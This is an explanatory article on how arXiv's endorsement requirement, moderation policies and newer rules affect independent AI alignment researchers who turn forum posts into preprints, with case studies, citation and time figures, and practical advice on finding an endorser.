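# arXiv endorsement and independent AI alignment researchers

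## What does arXiv require of a first-time author, and why?

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository of research papers, most of them in physics, mathematics and computer science. It opened in 1991, holds more than three million papers, and in July 2026 became an independent nonprofit after many years at Cornell University. Authors use it mainly for preprints, research papers that they make public before, or without, peer review. arXiv's volunteers and staff look over each submission and can hold, reclassify or reject it. arXiv calls this moderation, and it is much lighter than a journal's refereeing. In machine learning the preprint is often the version that people read and cite, whatever a journal or conference later does with it.

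Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, often appears on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum before arXiv. LessWrong is a public discussion forum that opened in 2009 and has a large readership in AI safety. Anyone can open an account, though moderators look at a newcomer's first post. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical alignment work. Only its members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. People at the big AI companies write on both sites, as do independent researchers, who have no position at a university, laboratory or research institute and live on grants, savings or an unrelated job.

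Since January 2004, arXiv has required an endorsement before someone submits a first paper in a subject area. An established arXiv author in that area, called an endorser, must confirm that the person may submit there. For most of the rule's history, a university email address was enough to avoid this step, and many people still describe the rule that way. Since 21 January 2026, the address alone has not been enough.

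### How endorsement works

The requirement falls on the submitter, the one author whose account uploads the paper. Coauthors need no endorsement of their own for that paper.

A newcomer starts a submission and picks a category, such as cs.LG (machine learning). Unless arXiv endorses the account automatically, it emails the newcomer an endorsement request with a six-character alphanumeric code. The newcomer forwards the request to a qualified endorser, who enters the code in a form on arXiv's site and votes for or against endorsement. An endorser who prefers not to vote can ignore the form.

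Only arXiv's administrators see the vote and any accompanying comment. A newcomer usually can't tell a refusal from an unread email, because the submission doesn't move forward in either case. The administrators keep a record of negative votes. Under arXiv's older wording, positive votes had to outnumber negative ones, so asking someone who voted no could set a newcomer back. The current wording requires at least one positive vote and omits the comparison with negative votes, so it is unclear how a negative vote now affects a newcomer.

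To qualify as an endorser, an author needs a certain number of arXiv papers in the area, and arXiv counts only papers between three months and five years old. In early December 2026, that means papers from roughly December 2021 to early September 2026, which excludes people who left the field long ago and people whose first papers came out this autumn. An endorser must also hold an active endorsement in the area and have claimed ownership of the papers that coauthors uploaded, by linking them to the endorser's own account. A researcher who has coauthored six papers but claimed none may be unable to endorse anybody.

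arXiv gives no single number for all fields. It says that it sets the threshold so that any active scientist with a few years in a field should pass. For cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category, arXiv's request emails have for years asked for three papers, in any of the computer science categories. That is a low bar in a field where people publish as often as they do in machine learning.

arXiv tells endorsers that they should know the author or see the paper, and should check that the paper suits the subject area. They don't have to read it closely or check that it is correct. They should refuse an author who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or whose work has no connection to current research in it. They may endorse only people who are submitting their own work, not someone submitting on an author's behalf, and they should keep an unpublished paper confidential, as a journal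 referee would. arXiv can revoke an endorsement if the author breaks its policies, and moderators can still reject a paper by an endorsed author.

One endorsement covers one endorsement domain, which is a group of related categories. Most of arXiv's top-level subject areas are a single domain each. The main exception is physics, where each subclass, such as accelerator physics, is its own domain. Computer science is a single domain, so the three papers can come from anywhere in it. An endorsement for cs.AI should therefore also cover cs.LG and cs.CY (computers and society), and most alignment papers would fit one of these three categories. A paper in statistics or economics would need another endorser.

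On its newer help page for mathematics, *Math Endorsement*, arXiv asks for one endorsement per "category", while its older general wording uses "domain". The difference is probably just loose wording, but if arXiv meant "category" literally and applied it to computer science, a newcomer would need a new endorser to move from cs.LG to cs.CY.

### What changed on 21 January 2026

Until January, arXiv usually endorsed first-time submitters automatically if they had an institutional email address, meaning one at a university or recognised research organisation, so they could submit at once. Jones (2026), who reported the rule change for *Science*, describes such an address as the only thing a first-time submitter needed. Anyone using a personal address had to find an endorser.

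arXiv tried a stricter arrangement in mathematics in December 2025 and extended it to its other subject areas on 21 January. First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their own field, whatever their address. People who have already posted in the same section of arXiv do not, as Jones notes, so the change left existing submitters alone.

arXiv still offers automatic endorsement, but an institutional email is no longer enough on its own. *Math Endorsement* lists both an institutional email and claimed ownership of a paper that a coauthor submitted as requirements. Even an account that meets both only "may" receive automatic endorsement.

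| Newcomer's position | Before the change | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email, no arXiv paper | Automatic endorsement in most cases | Must find an endorser |
| Institutional email, claimed paper that a coauthor submitted | Automatic endorsement in most cases | Automatic endorsement still possible |
| Personal email, no arXiv paper | Had to find an endorser | Must find an endorser |
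| Personal email, claimed paper that a coauthor submitted | At arXiv's discretion | Must find an endorser |

The third row describes most independent researchers, and it has not changed. The first row describes the person who lost the most in January, a new doctoral student whose supervisor has never put the student's name on a preprint.

### Why arXiv tightened the rule

arXiv has more papers coming in than its volunteers can read. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's own blog, gives the monthly counts: 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. In computer science, according to Gault (2026), a reporter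 at the technology news site 404 Media, submissions have risen sixfold. That is presumably since 2016, because a sixfold rise from 2024 would put computer science alone above the total for the whole site.

arXiv blames much of the rise on AI tools, which have made a plausible-looking paper cheap to produce. It allows authors to use such tools if they disclose it and the work meets its standards. Its complaint is about the papers that fall short: thin ones, slices of a single study spread over several papers, and dense text that a model wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result.

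Ralph Wijers, a University of Amsterdam astronomer who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, gave the clearest explanation of why the endorsement rule changed. He told Jones that fraudulent submissions were rising and that AI had generated a large fraction of them. He said the new rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from "sending some rubbish to arXiv".

The table above helps explain that remark. Junior people without a university address already needed an endorser, so the change could newly deter only those with an address. Universities give addresses to first-year undergraduates as well as professors, so an address shows that a person belongs to an institution, but not that they know the field. When a paper took months to write, the effort did some of the filtering. Once a model could draft one in an afternoon, the address was a poor filter. On this reading,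 arXiv was closing a gap in how it screened people with university addresses, not targeting independent researchers.

Endorsement rests on an older argument that peer review would be a better filter but is far too expensive at tens of thousands of papers a month. Endorsing an author takes someone outside arXiv a few minutes and requires almost nothing from arXiv itself. arXiv concedes that the system may be imperfect, and points out that people who fail to get an endorsement can still post on their own websites or submit to journals. That is little help to someone whose paper is already on a forum and who wants it on arXiv for that reason.

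arXiv acted because submissions were growing, and the figures show no sign of a slowdown since. Submissions reached a record in September 2026, eight months after the new rule. *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports a higher count, 42,152, for October, the first month in which arXiv also capped the number of papers per author. The count might have been higher still under the old rule, but checking that would require the number of newcomers who started a submission and never found an endorser, which none of these reports gives.

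Endorsement also does little about at least part of the problem. Dietterich complained about a fairly small group of authors who each submit many poor papers and use up a "disproportionate fraction of the moderators' time". Endorsement screens a person only once, at the first paper in a domain, so someone who gets through can keep submitting there without another endorsement. That is presumably why arXiv added the cap.

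### The objection that endorsement tests whom one knows

Critics of the rule can accept all of this and still object that, of two equally good papers, the one whose author has a friend in the field gets in sooner. An endorser gains nothing by helping a stranger, has no duty to answer, and must either know the person or take the time to look at a paper. arXiv itself advises newcomers to look for someone they know personally, and suggests that graduate students ask their thesis advisor. It also considers it inappropriate to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once.

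When *Science* reported the change, mindcrime, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, wrote that the "bar was already high for folks who aren't 'connected'" and now seemed much higher. The commenter supported arXiv's reasons, though, and thought the change was probably worth the added difficulty. The comment describes the trade-off fairly, but it is one person's reaction and doesn't show how many people the rule stops.

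*Open Letter* (2026), a more formal version of the complaint, appeared on 24 April 2026 in Zenodo, a repository that anyone can upload to. It reproduces an exchange between an independent researcher and arXiv's support staff from 11 to 16 January. The researcher asked six questions about how arXiv governs endorsement, and proposed that arXiv hold a newcomer's paper in a frozen or provisional state while someone with authority inside arXiv reviewed it. The researcher also disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation. By this account, arXiv answered "we cannot make exceptions", said "We do not maintain a list of potential endorsers" beyond what its site already shows, and closed the ticket without taking up the proposal.

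The letter's legal argument is that a neutral rule can still disproportionately harm a protected group, which US law calls disparate impact. It relies on Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which binds organisations that receive federal money, and on Cornell's federal funding. The Cornell premise is out of date, since arXiv left Cornell in July. The evidence is also thin, because the account comes from one party to the dispute and a single case cannot show that disabled researchers as a group fare worse. They plausibly do, if illness or disability keeps someone away from the departments and conferences where people meet potential endorsers, but showing this would take statistics.

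The exchange ended five days before the new rule took effect, so the letter describes the old one. Under that rule, an unaffiliated newcomer already had to find an endorser and, by this account, got no exception. The letter is therefore not evidence that the January change made things worse.

The two sides disagree about who should screen newcomers' papers. A provisional route with internal review would judge the paper and ignore the author's contacts, as the objection asks, but it would also send every newcomer's paper to the same people who are already behind. arXiv chose endorsement to avoid that work, so anyone who finds the rule unfair has to say who else should do it.

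arXiv does have a partial answer to the objection. An endorser may act on the paper alone, without knowing the author, and three papers in five years makes a very large number of people in computer science eligible. A stranger with a competent paper on a topic close to an endorser's own has a real chance. But the chance depends on somebody choosing to open an unsolicited attachment, in a year when unsolicited papers have become much more common and, on average, much worse.

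Since the January change, anyone who has never appeared on arXiv formally needs an endorser, whether or not they have an institutional affiliation. The change took a privilege away from affiliated newcomers but left the requirement for unaffiliated ones as it was, so mindcrime's fear of a much higher bar for independent researchers is mistaken about the formal requirement. Some independent researchers did lose a shortcut, because they still had a working university address from an old degree or job. Every new student without a claimed paper now needs an endorser too, so established authors probably get more requests, and a stranger's email has more competition.

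In practice, affiliated newcomers still have an advantage, because their endorser is likely to be a supervisor or colleague. arXiv's rules can also treat them differently after a first co-authored paper. Suppose two people, one with a university email address and the other with a personal one, write a paper with an established author, who uploads it, and both then claim it on arXiv. When each later submits a paper alone, the one with the university address may be endorsed automatically, while the other has to find an endorser.

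## What does a forum post gain from being on arXiv, and what does conversion cost?

A researcher who already has readers on LessWrong can avoid the endorsement rule by leaving the work there. The rule matters to them only if a preprint has benefits that the forum post doesn't.

Jan Brauner, a machine learning researcher, argued in an August 2022 LessWrong post that forum posts often benefit from being on arXiv. Brauner posts as JanB and, in *All of JanB's Comments + Replies*, confirms having written the piece. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022), a digest of that week's popular posts, summarizes the argument that posting on arXiv is easy, that the work will show up on Google Scholar, and that it will probably reach a broader readership. Google Scholar is Google's search engine for academic work and also counts citations.

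The fuller argument is that arXiv brings a post more readers. A preprint turns up in Google Scholar, and people who follow arXiv through newsletters and recommendation sites may come across it without looking for it. Some of them cite it, Google Scholar displays the count, and readers are more likely to open a paper that others have cited. Brauner hoped the wider readership would also bring useful feedback from outside the alignment community.

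Brauner also listed some smaller benefits. Someone writing for a machine learning conference or about alignment on Wikipedia looks more credible citing an arXiv paper than a forum post. A preprint may also secure credit for an idea if people who build on a forum post would otherwise feel free to claim all of it, though Brauner was unsure about this. A forum post also has a public date, so the preprint helps secure credit only with readers who don't count forum posts as publications.

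Brauner thought that most LessWrong posts should stay where they are, and that the best candidates for conversion are research contributions whose intended readers go beyond LessWrong. One example was Joe Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which reached arXiv more than a year after Carlsmith first published it. A conference paper would bring still more readers and citations, but it takes much more work.

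### Do the citations arrive?

The best-documented case concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the alignment theory nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote a forum post that sorted such failures into four kinds. David Manheim, who had discussed the subject with him at length, pushed for a paper. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains the four mechanisms in more detail. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credits Manheim with helping to write them up.

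In the discussion under Brauner's post, Manheim reported that the paper had drawn 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. That is a respectable number for a conceptual paper that was never published in a journal, and Manheim thought the exposure "very worthwhile". It is hard to tell how many of the 57 citations were due to arXiv, because Google Scholar has no comparable count for the original post. The paper was also longer and more polished than the post, which may explain some of the citations.

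Some of the extra readers may have come from economics and neighbouring fields. RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, listed 7 citations of the Goodhart paper in May 2026 on its page *David Manheim : Citation Profile*. (The match with Manheim's first-year figure is a coincidence.) RePEc leaves out most of computer science, so its count doesn't show the paper's current total. But the citations it records come from economics and neighbouring fields, where probably few people read the Alignment Forum regularly. The paper presumably got into RePEc because arXiv lists it under quantitative finance and statistics as well as cs.AI, a route that a forum post doesn't have.

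Google had indexed no citations of Manheim's two other examples. One was *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), a report that maps the main hypotheses and disagreements in debates about catastrophic AI risk. The other was a paper on the case for "highly reliable agent designs", a controversial approach to AI safety that MIRI championed. Manheim remembered both going up the year before, but arXiv received the MTAIR report on 19 June 2022, only two months before Brauner's post. The report had had little time to collect citations, so its lack of them is weak evidence either way.

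### Who is searching, and where

One commenter doubted that arXiv had much use beyond status. The commenter argued that searches for AI safety topics already return LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among the top results, and that a PDF is much less convenient to search or browse than a web page.

This seems right for readers inside the alignment community, who know the forums and also get the comments there. It fails for people who search elsewhere. A former research consultant who wrote evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government described looking mainly for published work, and almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository didn't index. A forum post on exactly the right question would have been excluded before anyone judged its quality. This is one person's account, but searching a fixed set of databases is a common way to compile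 such summaries.

A considerable amount of work is at stake. Around the end of 2020, the compilers of a bibliography of AI safety research had 358 web items in their database, of which 161 (45%) were forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. They said they had chosen web items fairly haphazardly, so the 45% isn't a reliable estimate for the field. They also ran into the problem that Brauner described. The posts had no citation counts, so they suggested using upvotes and numbers of comments to pick out the notable ones.

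Another commenter pointed out that a link to LessWrong signals membership of a "somewhat weird group", which can make it harder to get a stranger to take the content at face value. Some authors may prefer a forum's smaller audience, however. Authors have held back from publicising some reports because they feared speeding up AI development.

The value of a preprint depends mostly on the intended reader. A post replying to another post gains almost nothing from arXiv, but an experiment that machine learning researchers might build on, or an argument meant for people who advise governments, could gain a lot.

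### Hours and money

Brauner estimated that submitting takes under an hour if everything goes well. David Holmes, who had 28 papers on arXiv at the time, none of them in computer science, said it usually took less than 15 minutes. Both figures assume that the author already has something that looks like a paper. JanB later defended the estimate by saying that some LessWrong posts already do. Raemon, another user, replied that the post had made the obstacle sound like superficial style, when the real requirement might be 100 or more hours of research.

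For posts that don't look like papers, the best figures come from Issa Rice, who wrote the forum post behind the paper on highly reliable agent designs. Rice guessed that writing the post took less than 20 hours, not counting reading and thinking done for the MTAIR project. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim, the coauthor, spent another 20 to 60 and was surprised by the total. Conversion therefore took at least five times as long as writing the post.

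| Work | Before conversion | Conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart paper (Manheim and Garrabrant) | Well under 300 hours of direct work on the post, plus about 50 of comments and discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | 1,000 to 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of editing, for a couple of thousand dollars |
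| Paper on highly reliable agent designs | Under 20 hours of writing | 109 to 149 hours |

The MTAIR report was cheap to convert relative to its size because the team skipped the typesetting. They never moved it into LaTeX, the typesetting system that most arXiv authors in the field use, and they pasted in screenshots of their diagrams. At the other extreme, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, paid someone about $200 just to put a finished post into LaTeX. The post was a study of "grokking", in which a neural network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to generalise. (arXiv rejected the result anyway.)

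Manheim thought that a lot of the time spent converting Rice's post was worthwhile, because writing more, making figures and adding citations improved the paper. He saw no such benefit from making the prose more scholarly or from struggling with page margins and TikZ, the LaTeX package they used for diagrams. Neither author said how many of the hours went to the useful work.

These estimates are from 2022, and the tradeoff has probably changed since. A language model can now do most of the LaTeX, including diagrams, in minutes. That removes much of the work Manheim considered worthless and leaves the valuable part, which was the extra argument and the literature search. An author who also has the model write the prose risks producing the dense machine-written text that arXiv is trying to keep out.

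Even an easier conversion takes time away from research. In 2023, a commenter on *Publish or perish*, a forum post that urged alignment researchers to make their work legible to academics, objected to blanket advice because the time is worth spending for only some people and projects. The commenter saw no reason to assume that nearly everyone errs in the same direction, and thought it plainly false that academics don't read blog posts.

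A former neuroscientist, also commenting on *Publish or perish*, went further and called the forums far superior to journals. The commenter argued that waiting for peer review slows the exchange of ideas, and that experts discuss journal articles in private, while anyone can read the discussion on a forum. Posting a preprint avoids the wait for peer review. arXiv has no comment section, but an author can leave the forum post up and link the two.

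In a related discussion, one participant argued that forum researchers easily convince themselves they are making progress when referees would quickly find that the work duplicated something they hadn't read. Even without referees, the literature search that goes into a decent preprint would catch some of this duplication. For an independent researcher with no colleagues nearby, that may be worth more than the citations.

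### The 300-hour rule

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, wanted the forums' very best work on arXiv, but suggested that a post probably shouldn't go there if its content took less than 300 hours of labour. Standards on arXiv differ from those on a forum, and he didn't want people to fill arXiv with half-formed thoughts or anger its moderators. A researcher's first project usually wouldn't be good enough.

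Manheim agreed strongly that the best work belonged on arXiv, but of the three papers Manheim offered as reference points, two fit the rule badly and only the MTAIR report meets it easily. Rice's post and the paper made from it together took less than 170 hours. Garrabrant's post took well under 300 hours of direct work, though much more counting the earlier thinking and conversation.

How much the rule excludes depends on which hours count. If earlier thinking counts, it excludes little serious work, because an idea that someone has thought about for years will pass even if the writing took a weekend. Counting only direct work on the post would have excluded the Goodhart paper, which has 57 citations. Hendrycks offered the figure as a rule of thumb, and it is probably best taken as a warning that arXiv expects substantial research. AI tools have also made hours a worse guide than they were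 in 2022, as they did with university addresses.

### Making the forum post itself citable

Much of this work would be unnecessary if people could find and cite forum posts as easily as papers. In January 2023 a LessWrong user proposed giving each post a ready-made citation in BibTeX, the format LaTeX uses for references, as the mathematics question-and-answer site MathOverflow does for its pages. Nanda replied that this would be easy to build but only mildly useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts, which looked like the hard part.

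Getting web pages into Google Scholar may not be very hard. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, got the personal site gwern.net indexed by adding a few lines of metadata to each page. These tags, which readers don't see, give the title, author, publication date and address of the full text in a form that Google Scholar's software can read. Branwen copied them from another researcher's website that Google Scholar already indexed, and wasn't sure which ones were necessary. Google Scholar still sometimes treats citations of one work as citations of several, and Branwen merges them by hand.

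Metadata would help more than BibTeX export, because it would let people who search Google Scholar, like the consultant, find forum posts. The AI safety bibliography's compilers said that reference managers had become good enough for BibTeX export to save them little time. Posts are also easy enough to cite by hand. When a student writing a dissertation on AI and law asked how to justify citing LessWrong, one answer was to treat each post as the kind of source it most resembled, such as a white paper or an unreviewed article. Metadata wouldn't persuade a machine learning author who thinks a forum post looks bad in a reference list, so a preprint would still have an advantage with that reader.

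LessWrong does not seem to have adopted either idea. Apparently in 2026, a user was still asking for a citation tool and said the lack of one was part of why policy reports neglect forum research. A reviewer of the site's code replied that adding BibTeX and PDF export to each post's menu seemed reasonable, and offered to accept the change if someone else wrote it. There is no sign that anyone has taken up the offer. A site developer had nearly finished a PDF export by 2022 but then shelved it. A smaller obstacle, raised in the same exchange, is that many posts carry a username where a citation needs an author's name, which authors can fix by posting under their own names.

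## Is endorsement or moderation the larger obstacle?

An author who has turned a post into a paper still has to get past both endorsement and moderation. arXiv calls endorsement "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for acceptance. A submission can fail because its author never finds an endorser, because moderators decide it is a kind of writing arXiv doesn't take, or because they recognize it as a research paper but judge it too weak.

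Moderation looks like the larger obstacle for work that is submitted. In the two best-documented rejections of forum research, moderators turned the work down, so the endorsement requirement can't have stopped it. But these cases are a biased sample, because a rejected author has an email to show people, while someone who never finds an endorser probably leaves the work on the forum and says nothing.

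### The grokking and brain-like AGI rejections

Nanda wrote the grokking post with Tom Lieberum, and it was one of the posts that Brauner thought belonged on arXiv. They had trained a small neural network to do modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division) and worked out the algorithm it had learned. The post already had an introduction and a list of contributions, as a machine learning paper would. Brauner had said that submitting could be as easy as making a PDF, so Nanda printed the web page to PDF and uploaded it. The moderators replied that it was a "Blog post", a type of content arXiv does not accept.

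Hendrycks blamed the formatting, since Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, apparently thought well of the analysis itself. Brauner agreed. Nanda then submitted the LaTeX version, which arXiv also rejected, this time without giving a reason. Nanda gave up for the time being and counted the episode as evidence against the claim that posting to arXiv is easy.

The research reached arXiv about five months after the forum post. In January 2023 Nanda, Lieberum and three coauthors posted *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which presents the same core finding in the form of a conventional paper. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted it. The finding was evidently good enough for arXiv, but it is harder to say what made the difference, because the authors had rewritten the text, the author list was longer, and a different moderator may have looked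 at it.

arXiv also rejected an introduction to the safety of "brain-like" AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that works on the same principles as the human brain. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had written it as a series of posts and hired someone to write scripts to convert the whole series to a PDF. arXiv gave no reason for the rejection, and Byrnes put the PDF on OSF, a general research repository, instead. He was reluctant to speculate about the reason but suggested some possibilities: the single-column layout made without LaTeX, the casual tone and funny pictures, and content that was light on mathematics and "interdisciplinary in a weird way".

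Another possible reason is that the series is an introduction. arXiv says on its help page *Policies for specific content types* that it doesn't typically accept textbooks and that authors should not submit lecture notes that teach standard material. A moderator could have classed a book-length introduction as either, even if parts of it were original.

### Are moderators hostile to independent researchers?

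One commenter under Brauner's post thought moderation was the larger obstacle. The commenter wrote that arXiv had refused AI safety work before, took weeks to decide, gave no explanations, and allowed no appeal. The commenter also claimed that moderators "especially hate independent researchers without PhD and good affiliation" and that publishing in a second-tier journal was easier.

Manheim replied that this had never happened to him. He had posted to arXiv without an affiliation and, as far as he remembered, without mentioning a PhD. The Goodhart paper listed MIRI as Garrabrant's affiliation and none for Manheim. arXiv had even accepted his paper on "dynamic safety envelopes", which he now considered "poorly researched garbage" and below arXiv's standards. Manheim guessed that a post with more than 25 upvotes on the Alignment Forum, or more than 100 on LessWrong, would be unlikely to run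 into trouble.

Upvotes are a poor guide, though, because forum readers don't care whether a post looks like a paper, and the moderators who saw the grokking post apparently did. The charge of hostility isn't well supported either. The one explanation Nanda received concerned the type of document. Academics with secure jobs get rejections too. In *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, Hahn describes one from arXiv on the ground that the submission lacked "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research". The commenter's point about appeals doesn't match arXiv's current policy. ArXiv allows them, although it gives no feedback with the decision and sometimes wants a journal to accept the paper first.

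Still, these accounts can't rule out bias. They cover three rejections and a handful of acceptances, most of them from one discussion that began in 2022, and the authors chose whether to report them. A fair test would compare similar papers by affiliated and unaffiliated authors, and only arXiv has the data for that. When moderators give no reason for a rejection, the author can't tell whether affiliation played a part.

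The old successes probably also make moderation look easier than it is now. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held for review had climbed even faster than the rejection rate, and that many of those papers are rejected.

### Format, category and content

Hendrycks advised using the standard template of a big machine learning conference, such as ICLR or NeurIPS, rather than relying on automatic export from a blog. Holmes also suspected that moderators were less likely to flag a paper submitted as LaTeX files. LaTeX isn't strictly necessary, since one commenter made a Word document look like LaTeX output, printed it to PDF, and had no problem. Nanda's second rejection shows that using LaTeX doesn't guarantee acceptance. arXiv expects carefully prepared sections, figures and references and a fairly neutral tone,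 so jokes and asides that work well on LessWrong are a risk.

The choice of category matters because each has its own moderators. Hendrycks recommended cs.CY for conceptual and philosophical pieces. Technical deep learning work should go to cs.LG, or to the computer vision or language category if it fits there, and not to cs.AI alone. The stat.ML category is for a more statistical and theoretical audience. Holmes added that every extra category brings in another set of moderators, so a nervous author should cross-list as little as possible.

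Content is harder to fix. *Policies for specific content types* lists what arXiv typically rejects, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects, undergraduate research and very short work. Blog posts aren't on the list, but a lot of forum writing fits one of these categories. A research agenda is a proposal for future research, and many posts are only a few paragraphs long. Hendrycks said moderators had reminded some professors that papers at the level of a Stanford undergraduate team project would probably be rejected, so hard work and correct formatting won't get a paper with a thin result accepted.

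*Moderating principles* (2022), a blog post by the founding moderator of cs.CL (computation and language), gives the clearest account of how a moderator draws these lines. To count as scholarly, a paper had to answer a specific question, review other papers systematically, or present a dataset that others could use. Reports whose whole thesis was "I did a thing" failed, as did short sketches of an idea without results, though a more developed proposal might pass. The moderator also typically rejected "hyper-interdisciplinary" papers, which join language to some remote subject, because it was too hard to tell scholarship from a crank's manifesto. Byrnes's guess about weird interdisciplinarity fits this well, although nothing suggests that this moderator handled the series.

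The cs.CL moderator did not require a result to be novel, interesting or even correct, but these were one person's policies. Another moderator could be stricter, since arXiv's general policy allows moderators to decline a paper for lack of originality, novelty or significance. That much discretion may be part of why Manheim's weakest paper got through while a strong interpretability study failed twice.

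Many forum posts criticise a particular paper, and these face an easier standard because arXiv accepts "comments-on" papers that need not be complete papers. With rare exceptions, the criticised paper must also be on arXiv, and the commenter must put that paper's identifier in the title or comments field. Each author may submit only one comment per paper and must add any later points as a new version of that comment.

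Resubmitting after a rejection has become harder since 2022. arXiv warns that authors whose work it has declined should expect closer scrutiny next time. Its October 2026 cap also allows each submitter only two new papers per calendar month, which Boboris describes as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, points out that rejected submissions count towards the limit, while papers that a coauthor submits do not. Someone who submitted a printed web page and then a LaTeX version in the same month, as Nanda might have, would have to wait until the next month to submit anything else.

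### Review articles and position papers

On 31 October 2025 arXiv announced a rule that matters more for conceptual alignment work than layout does. *Attention Authors* (2025) explains that arXiv will now consider a computer science review article (a survey of existing research) or position paper (an argument for a view) only after it has passed peer review and been accepted at a journal or conference. Authors must supply proof of acceptance, and arXiv will probably reject the paper without it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. arXiv introduced the rule because it was receiving a large number of these papers, many of them AI-generated.

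The Decoder also reports that ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology. This exemption covers only research, not everything submitted to cs.CY, where such papers usually go. A study of how chatbots change hiring would be exempt, but an essay arguing that governments should restrict their use in hiring would presumably count as a position paper in any computer science category.

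The best available estimate also suggests that cs.CY has no general exemption. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) used two detection methods to compare review papers with other research papers, and found that the rule could cut cs.CY by 50%, far more than some other parts of computer science. Hendrycks's advice to put conceptual work in cs.CY may still be right about the audience, but it now directs authors to a category that the rule could affect heavily.

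The same study raises doubts about whether the rule targets the right papers. AI-generated text was more common among review papers, as arXiv had said, but reviews are so outnumbered by other papers that there were almost six AI-generated non-review papers for every AI-generated review. arXiv could answer that reviews are easier to mass-produce and that it had to start somewhere, but the rule still disadvantages independent researchers with careful, human-written surveys.

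The rule also weakens the evidence from Manheim's successes. The paper on highly reliable agent designs sets out other people's arguments for a research approach, and the MTAIR report maps a debate. A moderator today might well call either a review and ask for proof of peer review. The Goodhart paper is easier to defend as research, because it proposes its own classification.

### The one-year ban for unchecked AI text

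In May 2026 Dietterich announced, in a post that 404 Media reported, that arXiv had clarified its penalties for authors who don't check what a language model writes for them. The penalty is a one-year ban and requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to nonexistent papers, or a model's remarks to the user or placeholder numbers left in the text. arXiv runs a detection algorithm, and readers can report papers it misses.

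Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year suspension ends. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, wrote that any later submission must first be accepted by a peer-reviewed venue, and noted that the announcement came in a thread on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. Sigurðsson gave a milder account in July, telling CERN Courier that arXiv imposes that condition in a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed papers. His account is probably the better guide because it is later and he is arXiv's scientific director. Even so, an independent researcher could need years to get three papers accepted.

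Someone who wrote the original post by hand should be able to avoid the ban easily. The risk arises if, when turning the post into a paper, they ask a model to add the academic references it lacked and don't look each one up. arXiv typically holds responsible all coauthors who agreed to be listed, so an established researcher who coauthors a newcomer's paper is taking a risk too. That could make such coauthors more cautious, or at least more inclined to check the bibliography.

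### Three kinds of post

For an author who has never appeared on arXiv and has an empirical interpretability study like Nanda's, endorsement comes first and may well be the harder step. The 2025 rule doesn't apply because the study is research, and many people who publish in cs.LG could judge whether it belongs there. A moderator might then mistake the study for a blog post, but using a conference template and rewriting it in the style of a paper should reduce that risk. After that, acceptance depends on whether the result is substantial enough.

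Moderators will probably see a conceptual argument about AI risk as a position paper if it mainly urges labs or governments to do something. In that case, there is little point in looking for an endorser until a journal or conference has accepted it. An argument that answers a narrow question, or proves something under stated assumptions, has a better claim to be research. Its author would first need an endorser, and then approval from a moderator with a lot of discretion. Rewriting a broad essay in this way may improve it, but can also remove the part the author most wanted people to read.

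Moderation is most clearly the larger obstacle for a literature overview. It is a review article, so it must pass peer review first, however many endorsers its author knows. After a journal accepts it, the author will still need an endorsement unless a coauthor who already has one submits the paper, but a stranger will then have much better grounds for giving one.

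## How can an independent researcher get a first paper out?

An unaffiliated newcomer whose paper suits arXiv can either find an endorser or write with someone who doesn't need one. Finding an endorser takes less time, and it is the only way to get a finished solo paper onto arXiv. Writing with an established coauthor usually takes months, but the coauthor can often endorse the newcomer's next paper. Other repositories and journals don't require an endorsement, though most have fewer readers in machine learning.

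### Writing to an endorser

Suppose someone without an affiliation has finished a first paper on interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and wants to post it in arXiv's cs.LG category. They first register an account, which involves naming an institution or organisation. An independent researcher shouldn't borrow one, because arXiv warns in *Author Registration* that misrepresenting an affiliation, for any reason, can bring immediate and permanent suspension. Each person may have only one account, so a suspended author can't open another. The affiliation must also be current, so someone who left a university years ago shouldn't claim it, even if the old email address still works.

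The researcher then starts a submission, chooses cs.LG and receives the endorsement request by email. arXiv recommends looking for endorsers through the recent arXiv papers that the new paper cites. Each abstract page has a link at the bottom labelled "Which of these authors are endorsers?" and gives the submitter's email address under "Submission history". The submitter may not be an endorser, and is often a junior first author with too few papers to endorse anyone. In that case, the researcher has to find an eligible senior author's address on a personal or university website.

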